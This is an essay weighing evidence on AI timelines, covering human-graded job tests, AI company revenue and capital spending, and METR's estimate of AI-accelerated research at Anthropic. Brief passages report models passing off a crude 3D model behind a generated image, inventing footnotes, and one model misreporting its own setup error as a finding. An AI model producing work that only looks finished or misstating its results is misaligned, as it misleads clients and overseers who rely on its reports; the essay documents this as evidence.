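The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. They tuned it on older models' work until its overall success rate matched the human evaluators', then gave it work from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to catch the substitution. If newer models are better at producing work that only looks finished, automatic judges' scores will diverge further from what clients would pay for, so planners should rely only on results that people have judged.

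In mathematics, where barriers are low and answers are easy to check, the delay between high test scores and real results can be short. The essay *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* argued against short timelines partly because models did better than most mathematicians on FrontierMath yet had not produced a new theorem on their own. But in December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The FrontierMath scores were the best early warning available, and anyone who dismissed them as irrelevant to real mathematics would have missed it. Few other jobs have such low barriers and easily checked answers, so it would be rash to expect the same speed in management or medicine.

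### Inside the AI companies

Staff at AI companies know the tools well, have early access to the best models and don't need permission to use them. If slow adoption alone explained the gap between test scores and economic effects, agents at these companies should already do most of the work on their own.

OpenAI's figures support both explanations. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year. Few businesses elsewhere use AI nearly as intensively, which suggests that adoption lags outside the AI industry. But the agents failed at more than half of those tasks, and success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to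 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Reliability looks even worse. Figures in Naam's comparison imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes. An employer who wants to stop checking the agents' work cares more about that 12-minute figure than about the 46%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, similarly reports that the model is far from being able to replace the company's own scientists and engineers. Because the companies have a financial interest in their models looking capable, these admissions deserve more weight than their claims of success.

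### Tests of judgement

A model can solve very hard software tasks and still show poor judgment in more open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks meant to test such judgement. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers score the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without being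 one its staff would want to use. In that case, models still lack the ability but are getting closer to it.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset behind *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which it used in its September tests of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The dataset contains 951 critiques of position texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated how central each critique's target is to the position, how strongly the critique attacks it, and how correct and clear the critique is. They also noted how much of the text was irrelevant, and gave each critique an overall rating. A model does well if its ratings are close to the experts', or if it puts two critiques of the same text in the same order as they do.

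The philosophy task is relevant to economic effects because a research manager does something similar when deciding which objection to a proposal is serious. Its weakness is that it scores agreement with a few experts, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgement than the raters would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. The project grew out of an experiment in February 2026 by Anson Ho, a researcher there, who gave agents three tasks:

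- Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model. The agent's version worked, but its predictions differed greatly from the original's.
- Writing an article from survey results. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho would still rather have started again from scratch.
- Copying a finished article into two publishing systems. One agent moved the main text successfully and then invented the footnotes.

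Ho gave a 50% chance that AI would manage the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. He did not expect to lose his job then, because his work would shift to whatever AI still did badly. For instance, if AI wrote good podcast questions in advance, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording.

The October round covered five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the output against the standard they apply to colleagues, where 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure because a manager would reject or revise every one of those pieces of work. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish, so 22%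 of the runs returned no answer, and it reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including two newer than any in the October round. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of test scores. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

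That last weakness would be a serious problem for automated research, because a team of agents can improve on its first attempts only if something in the process can identify which attempt is better. The AI judge for the freelance projects failed in much the same way.

If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks and OpenAI's gained none, so planners should not infer a stall or a surge from one company's models. The test is also biased because tasks can be removed once AI does them well. In October, Epoch AI removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If every task AI masters is removed, AI will always appear to fail the test, so the number of tasks removed is as informative as the average score.

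Learning on the job is the ability with the least sign of progress. A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week usually avoids it in the second. Epoch AI tests for this by having models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and in July it saw little evidence that they learned from experience. If that is still true after another year of new models, it would be a better reason to expect long timelines than any of the averages above. Developers might find a way around this weakness, for example by giving agents detailed written notes.

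On balance, the evidence points to both limited capability and slow adoption. Agents cannot yet do most whole jobs to a professional standard, so slow adoption is not the full explanation. But most of the measured shortfalls have been shrinking within a year. This is roughly what someone with short timelines would expect.

### Whether the signpost comes too late

AI could automate AI research before it has much effect on the rest of the economy. If so, a safety team waiting for productivity figures to rise would get that evidence too late for its plan to matter.

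Suppose AI triples the output of 10,000 AI researchers, each of whom produces ten times as much economic value as the average worker. The gain equals the output of 200,000 average workers, or about 0.1% of the US workforce. National statistics would not show this gain, even though AI development might have become much faster.

Some researchers think AI has begun to accelerate AI research. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is less sure that progress would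 keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

This reply succeeds against the economic half of the signpost. Suppose another year of ordinary productivity growth has a 95% chance if timelines are long and 85% if they are short. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so the planner who starts at 60% on short timelines should drop only to 57%.

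It weakens the evidence on missing abilities much less, because automated AI research needs many of the same abilities. Designing evaluations is part of a safety researcher's job, and choosing the right measure of success is part of what the AI Futures Project means by research taste. If models stopped improving at such work, that would be visible before the milestone, while the plan could still change.

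### The case that broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines, rejects the order of events that the reply assumes. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI able to take over research completely would need so many abilities that it could also do many other jobs. Besides reasoning, researchers run experiments, work with colleagues and keep long projects on course. Companies would find profitable uses for those abilities elsewhere long before AI could do the whole research job.

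*Five Hinge‑Questions* summarises another of Erdil's arguments, that the major advances in AI methods each took between a thousand and a hundred thousand days of computing on a single chip. More automated researchers would not help much without more chips, and the money for chips depends on AI becoming useful across the economy. If Erdil is right, missing economic effects are an early signpost, because broad automation must be under way before research can speed up much.

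Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They think AI will have to learn many jobs by doing them, and that organisations will allow this only gradually where mistakes have serious consequences. In their view, no one can compress that experience into a few months in a data centre, however capable the software is.

The same essay describes an argument by Zheng and Ramani that even successful automation may barely show up in growth figures. The argument rests on Baumol's law, which says that the slowest essential sector holds back the whole economy. If AI did half of all work for free and people still did the rest at the old speed, output could only double. Over ten years, though, doubling would mean growth of about 7% a year, far more than rich countries normally achieve. Baumol's law can therefore explain weak growth only while AI does a small share of the work.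 If AI did 10% of the work, total output would rise by about 11%, which over a decade would be easy to mistake for a normal period of good growth.

Recent evidence weakens the strongest form of Erdil's case. Davidson thinks a doubling in the pace of progress that comes mainly from more research labour rules out the claim that extra labour is useless without extra chips. The doubling does not show that agents can run the whole research process without the abilities that other jobs need. Erdil and Barnett could accept it and still expect the last, hardest parts of research to be automated at about the same time as other skilled work.

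A planner who cannot decide between these views can still use the signpost by weighting each one. Suppose two years of flat economic data, after agents have become reliable at whole jobs, would have a likelihood ratio of 4 if Erdil is right about the order of events and 1.1 if he is wrong. A planner who gives Erdil's view a 25% chance should use a ratio of roughly 1.8, which lowers a 60% probability to about 45%.

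### What should count, and for how long

*Five Hinge‑Questions* instead proposes a test that would favour the short-timeline view if any G7 country had three straight years of 6% growth in income per head before capable robots are common. The test is clear enough to settle a bet, but it is useless for planning because it could confirm short timelines only after three years of upheaval.

Human judgements of whole pieces of work give a much earlier reading. As with time horizons, a year is a reasonable minimum.

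| Measure | Late 2026 | Reading after a year that favours longer timelines | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects done to a professional standard | 15.8% | Below 20% | Testers change the budget or the set-up |
| Epoch AI's grading of its own work | Best model at 82%, one task already dropped | No further task reaches the employee standard | One small organisation sets the tasks and the standard |
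| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours, completed unaided | 46% | Below 50% | Staff hand over harder tasks as models improve |

The thresholds are judgements, set low enough that a slowdown alone would not trigger them. They count only if scores on automatically checked tests keep rising, because if everything stalls at once, the cause is a general slowdown, which the time horizon already captures.

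If the two public measures stall but the companies' internal results keep improving, a likelihood ratio of 2 seems about right, which is again too weak to change the plans of the planner who starts at 60%. If OpenAI's figure also stalls, slow adoption is an unlikely explanation because barriers inside the company are low, and a ratio of 4 would be defensible. The planner's estimate then falls to 27%, and the planner should direct new grants and hires towards longer timelines while leaving existing teams in place.

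Effects on productivity and employment should be given longer to appear, counting from when agents complete most whole jobs to a professional standard. Before then, the agents' limitations are an obvious explanation for the absence of economic effects. If firms still use agents for only a small share of their work two years after agents reach that standard, an organisation preparing for mass unemployment should expect it considerably later.

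## A fall in investment or revenue growth

AI companies' revenue should respond to a slowdown long before national productivity figures do, because customers can stop increasing their spending within weeks. Revenue also affects how fast AI improves. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the computing power produces better AI. A fall in revenue growth could therefore be evidence that models are already improving more slowly, or it could have an unrelated cause, in which case it could slow later improvement but isn't evidence about what AI can do now.

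### Revenue and spending in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, largely in data centres and the computers inside them. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), that was 84% more than a year earlier. Their planned capital spending for 2026 totals $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, but even that would be a rise of only 35–39%.

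These companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027 and their businesses bring in no more cash than before, they will need to raise at least $200 billion from outside. Some of Microsoft's rivals were already relying more on capital markets in October, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

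AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. You and Bye put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the figure passed $100 billion by July, although forecasters with excellent track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

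OpenAI's growth then stalled. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. This is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. A company that triples its revenue every year grows by 20% every two months, so a two-month pause would explain most of the shortfall. The pause also followed a 50% jump in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

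Anthropic raised $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, as Kitson reported in *Anthropic sees valuation fall back below $2tn after strong stock market debut* (2026). They fell to about $76 five days after the debut but had risen to about $120 by 4 December.

### How long a fall in revenue takes to reach the models

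Slower revenue growth affects AI capabilities through a chain of decisions, each with its own delay:

1. Investors lower their expectations. Share prices react within hours, while private investors may not reconsider until a company next asks for money.
2. Companies revise their spending plans. The large technology companies update these every quarter, but contracts limit how much they can cut. Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026.
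3. Lower spending means fewer new chips within months, and fewer new data centres after about two years.
4. New models turn out weaker than they would have been, up to nine months later.

Assuming companies take three months to a year to change their plans, a fall in revenue would take one to two years to have its full effect on new models if they cut chip orders, and three to four years if they cut only new construction. These rough estimates suggest that a funding problem starting now would hardly affect a plan focused on 2027.

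Cash reserves can lengthen the delay. Forlini reports that OpenAI has $130 billion and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, so it could sustain losses at that rate for almost three years. But if OpenAI tripled its $50 billion compute budget in 2027 and its revenue stayed flat, the reserves would last less than a year.

Growth in the industry's total computing power could also slow sharply without a crash, simply because spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, so that 60% of it is less than a year old, and each dollar buys a third more computing power the next year. Flat spending would then increase the total by only 80%, and half the spending would increase it by 40%. Doubling the total would require companies to spend 25% more.

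### How much different kinds of financial news reveal

Share prices react fastest but are the least informative. Anthropic's share price rose by more than half in the ten days to 4 December, though the prospects for AI did not change that much. It had fallen 8.5% along with other AI shares on the day after its stock market debut, according to Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026). The later drop to $76 had no clear cause, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

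A share price also reflects the rest of a company's business. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in one day in October, the worst day in its history. Yet revenue from Google's cloud business, which sells computing power and AI services, had more than doubled. Investors worried about slower growth in search advertising, partly because AI might replace it, so the fall was closer to a sign that AI was succeeding than that it was failing.

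Borrowing can amplify these swings. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI, lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders had demanded more collateral in July, and the fund had to sell much of its portfolio. Yet BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, so its value must have more than quintupled by the end of June. The loss shows the risk of investing with borrowed money but provides almost no evidence about AI timelines.

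Funding rounds are somewhat more informative because investors commit large sums and can examine a company's accounts. In December OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, even after lowering its target and its valuation. But investors had given Anthropic four times as much only weeks earlier, which suggests that they had more doubts about OpenAI than about AI in general.

Spending plans are better evidence. Sarma and colleagues consider capital investment a useful signal because it reflects informed bets by people with money at stake. The reason for a change still matters. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers had delivered capacity late, and its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply. Plans for the following year are also more informative than plans for the current year, because companies have already committed to most of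 those.

If a buyer has to pay a penalty to cancel an order, the cancellation is strong evidence about that buyer. It is weaker evidence about the industry, because another company may take the chips, leaving total computing power unchanged. Companies with long contracts would probably stop signing new ones before they cancelled old ones, so a fall in Google's $924 billion of commitments could be an earlier warning than a fall in its spending.

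### Separating financial causes from technical ones

| Cause of the pullback | What else should happen | What it implies for timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointing capabilities | Use stalls at several companies, even though they have new models and spare chips | Longer, even before computing power slows |
| High interest rates or too much debt | Use keeps growing while companies that borrowed heavily cut spending | Longer only if computing power grows more slowly as a result |
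| Competition | One company's revenue stalls while its rivals keep growing | Little change |

OpenAI's revenue seems to be flat mostly because of competition. The Wall Street Journal report attributed the flat revenue partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and Forlini adds that Google's newest model was gaining users and Anthropic was doing well with business customers. However, Landymore cites insiders who attributed it to existing customers not spending more, which would also fit a general slowdown in demand. Anthropic's next quarterly accounts should help settle this. If its revenue kept growing quickly, customers were probably switching, but a stall at both companies would be much more worrying.

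Until then, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 seems reasonable, which would lower the 60% planner's probability of short timelines to 58%. Competition can also force companies to cut prices, so revenue can stall while AI use grows. Planners should therefore check usage as well as revenue.

The telecoms crash after 2000 shows how far investment can fall for financial reasons. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for demand that came years later than they expected. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and American telecoms companies roughly halved their yearly capital spending. But internet traffic kept growing rapidly, the number of high-speed connections in the United States roughly quadrupled between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003, and the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors doubled. It would have been badly wrong to infer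 from the crash that the internet had been overrated.

A similar crash would probably slow AI more. Fibre lasts for decades, and the boom had left far more of it than anyone was using, so traffic could grow without much new investment. But Google's servers have useful lives of about six years, and Microsoft has no spare capacity. AI would still improve, but a long funding shortage would slow it considerably.

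The large companies increasingly need outside money, which makes a crash of this kind more likely whether timelines are short or long. A crash would therefore be weaker evidence for long timelines now than it would have been when these companies had plenty of cash.

### Dating the Automated Coder from revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began using revenue as one of three ways to forecast the Automated Coder, alongside time horizons and coding uplift. The method works as follows:

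1. The forecasters fit a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the ability of its models. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index.
2. They guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it reached the Automated Coder milestone.
3. The curve converts that revenue into a level of ability, and their model estimates when AI will reach it.

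This is better than extrapolating revenue over time because the forecast can account for slower data centre construction or faster AI research. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold revenue growth, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth.

All three methods gave similar dates. Each forecaster then combined them and adjusted the result. The medians in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These are now outdated, since Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts in November after METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed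 their existing views.

The guess in the second step is a particular weakness. The simpler calculation in the table below extrapolates from Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July 2026 to three invented revenue levels for the Automated Coder.

| Yearly revenue growth | Years to $300 billion | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
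| 1.5 times | 3.8 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

A tenfold error in the guess moves the date by little more than a year if revenue grows sixfold annually, but by almost six years if it grows 50% annually. The method is therefore least precise when growth is slow, the case that would interest someone looking for signs of long timelines.

Total revenue also includes a lot of income unrelated to programming. A comment on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues suggests the narrower test of whether revenue from AI coding is about to exceed the combined pay of all software engineers. This is closer to the milestone's definition, but if competition kept prices low, AI could do most of the world's coding and still bring in much less than the engineers were paid.

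Revenue has also grown at a different pace from capabilities. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by members of the same project, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd points out that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, even though events overall had moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Some of the growth comes from more people adopting existing models. You and Bye expect revenue to keep rising for a while even if models stop improving. Rising revenue could therefore hide a technical stall for a year or more.

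The opposite error, taking slower revenue growth as a sign of slower AI progress, is more dangerous for someone with a short-timeline plan. A company that expected AI to transform its research might move chips from paying customers to its researchers, and its revenue growth would then fall just as AI progress sped up. Planners who see revenue growth slow should check how companies are using their chips before lengthening their timelines.

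### Donors with AI wealth

A crash could also reduce funding for AI safety if donors hold much of their wealth in AI companies. A holding of Anthropic shares worth about $63 million on 24 November was worth $100 million on 4 December, and a collapse would be larger than that swing and last longer. If the crash also slowed AI progress, slow projects such as founding a research field would become more valuable just as funding for them fell.

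An organisation that depends on such donors can hedge by asking for several years of funding in advance, or by encouraging donors to sell some shares while prices are high. The donors would miss further gains if the boom continued. But if AI soon became transformative, there would be little time to spend those gains well.

### Readings that should count

| Measure | Late 2026 | Reading over a full year that favours longer timelines | How it can mislead |
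|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Up 3.5 times between January and August | Less than 1.5 times | Price cuts, gains by other companies, or chips moved from customers to research |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Up 84% on a year earlier | Up less than 25%, with no faster growth planned for the next year | Late deliveries, or data centres that other companies pay for and lease to them |

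The revenue threshold comes from the extrapolation above, in which growth of 1.5 times puts the trillion-dollar milestone beyond the end of a five-year plan. The spending threshold is the growth needed to double the world's AI computing power in a year. Both depend on rough assumptions, so a result just below either one should count for little.

If both readings appear but AI keeps getting better at whole jobs, the cause is probably financial. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would lower the planner's forecast from 60% to 50%, which is not enough to change anything in the earlier example. If AI has also stopped getting better at whole jobs, a ratio of 4 for all the evidence together would lower the forecast from 60% to 27%, enough to redirect new grants and hires. A later slowdown in computing power should then lower it only a little more.

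## How much AI speeds up AI research

A shortage of money or chips would slow AI progress, but AI's own contribution to research could make up for much of the loss. The latest estimate for one leading company is that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. At that pace, five years would bring as much progress as eight and a half years without AI's help, so a milestone that looked eight years away would fall within a five-year plan. Other factors would have to cut the pace by about 40% to cancel this speedup.

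The factor can also grow, since better AI should be better at AI research. Revenue also funds further progress, but slowly, because companies must first order chips and build data centres. A company can use a new model for research as soon as it has trained it. Weak effects on the wider economy would therefore offer little reassurance, because the whole process could run inside one company. But if AI sped up research only slightly, the case for short timelines would lose one of its main supports.

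### From faster coding to faster progress

People use "speed-up" for coding uplift and also for two broader quantities. Researcher uplift is how much more a researcher gets done in total, including planning experiments and interpreting results. AI research acceleration is how much faster AI itself improves.

In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) shows how a large increase in code can shrink to a modest gain in the pace of AI progress. The starting point is a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*: in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The calculation then has two steps:

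1. Before AI, researchers spent roughly half their time coding. In the standard formula economists use for combining inputs, research output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code, if everything else stays the same. Eight times the code gives √8, or 2.83 times the output per researcher.
2. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Greenblatt has suggested that it is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With 2.83 times the labour and no extra compute, progress is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times as fast.

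Doubling the pace would require a researcher uplift of 3.52, which on the same assumptions means writing about twelve times as much code. A researcher who can write a program in an hour instead of a day still has to decide what to test, wait for chips and work out what the results mean.

Kwa finds that the 2.83 figure hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers shift time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in total code requires each hour of coding to produce about 23 times as much. If it substitutes well, they spend most of their time coding, and producing about five times as much per hour is enough. In both cases, they get between 2.75 and 2.91 times as much done.

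The amount of code written is weaker evidence, and Anthropic thinks it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the researcher uplift to about twofold. Kwa's own best guess is 2.5, though other METR staff disagree with the modelling.

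Cotra adds that better models come from training compute as well as better algorithms, and growth in training compute has not sped up. Algorithms therefore have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour uplift has to be the square of that, or four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it would need to be about ten by now.

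Kwa and Cotra therefore disagree by a factor of three about how much faster engineers must work to double the pace of AI progress, and neither figure comes from a measurement. Until that gap narrows, even a perfect measurement of engineers' speedup would leave the pace of AI progress very uncertain, so it is better to measure the pace directly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR did this between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

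METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined, and METR is uncertain how it relates to wider ability.

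The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score on Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is too narrow for planning because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

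When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals', which would favour the higher estimate. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later acceleration look too large. Many of the tests are close to saturation, however, which could make the acceleration look too small.

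### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

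AI still contributes mostly by helping people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share is below 50%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and METR's confident exclusion covers only training compute. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if the supply of chips is fixed, but only twice the labour if experiment compute also doubles.

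An incentive to buy more chips does not show that Anthropic gave its researchers enough of them. Compute for experiments was already growing before October 2025, so it can explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up. But Tadepalli's argument affects how much weight signposts deserve, as well as how credit for the acceleration is divided. If half of the acceleration depends on a faster supply of chips, a slowdown in computing power or investment would remove that half, and those signposts would deserve more weight than METR's 80% suggests.

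The table shows how much AI alone would speed up progress under different assumptions. Each figure is one plus the increase in pace multiplied by AI's share of that increase.

| Pace of progress compared with before | If AI's share is 50% | If AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.7 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |

### The AI Futures Project's November calculation

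Lifland and colleagues use the figure of 1.7, which follows from METR's two main estimates, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive of the three forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

The earlier bottleneck calculation helps explain the surprise. Kokotajlo's median for coding uplift in August was 2. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI helps with nothing else, researcher uplift is √2, or 1.41, and progress is only 1.2 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast through coding alone, coding uplift would have to be about seven. So either coding uplift was already far higher than Kokotajlo thought, or AI helps with much more than coding, or METR's estimate is too high.

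The group used several methods to work out what an acceleration of 1.7 means for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
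| Extend the growth in uplift gained from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The group's overall forecast for this milestone is 2027, a large change from August, when even Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

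The earliest date in the table is the least trustworthy. It comes from a model that had given the present situation a very low probability, so the simulations that pass the filter have unusual settings and may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They looked for the source of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

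The methods are not independent either. Several use METR's estimate and others use Anthropic's internal figures, so a mistake in either source would move several dates at once. When a forecaster gives a result less than a 4% chance and a noisy measurement then shows that result, part of the surprise is probably measurement error, so someone who found the August forecast reasonable should settle on a figure somewhat below 1.7.

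An estimate from Anthropic gives some support for a high figure. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR reported. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Why other measurements range from 1.04 to 12

OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These are success rates, so they have to be converted before they can be compared with a speed-up. If agents did 46% of a researcher's work in zero time and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would get 1.85 times as much done (1/0.54). The March equivalent is 1.3 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, the October figure implies that progress is about 1.4 times as fast.

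This conversion could overstate the acceleration, because staff spend time checking the agents' work and choose which tasks to hand over. It could understate it, because staff also do shorter tasks, on which agents may succeed more often, and can run experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. An acceleration of 1.4 is lower than the AI Futures Project's 1.7 but well within METR's uncertainty range.

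The lowest figures come from a METR study in which software developers worked with AI on some tasks and without it on others, and the results implied an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. In February, METR (2026) explained why these results are probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which removed people who were likely to gain the most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once. METR calls the data very weak evidence about how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025. The study is also nine months older than the assessment of Anthropic.

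Staff surveys at Anthropic give much higher numbers. Average self-reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to spring 2026. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. METR (2026) gave the Anthropic survey little weight in a May review, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

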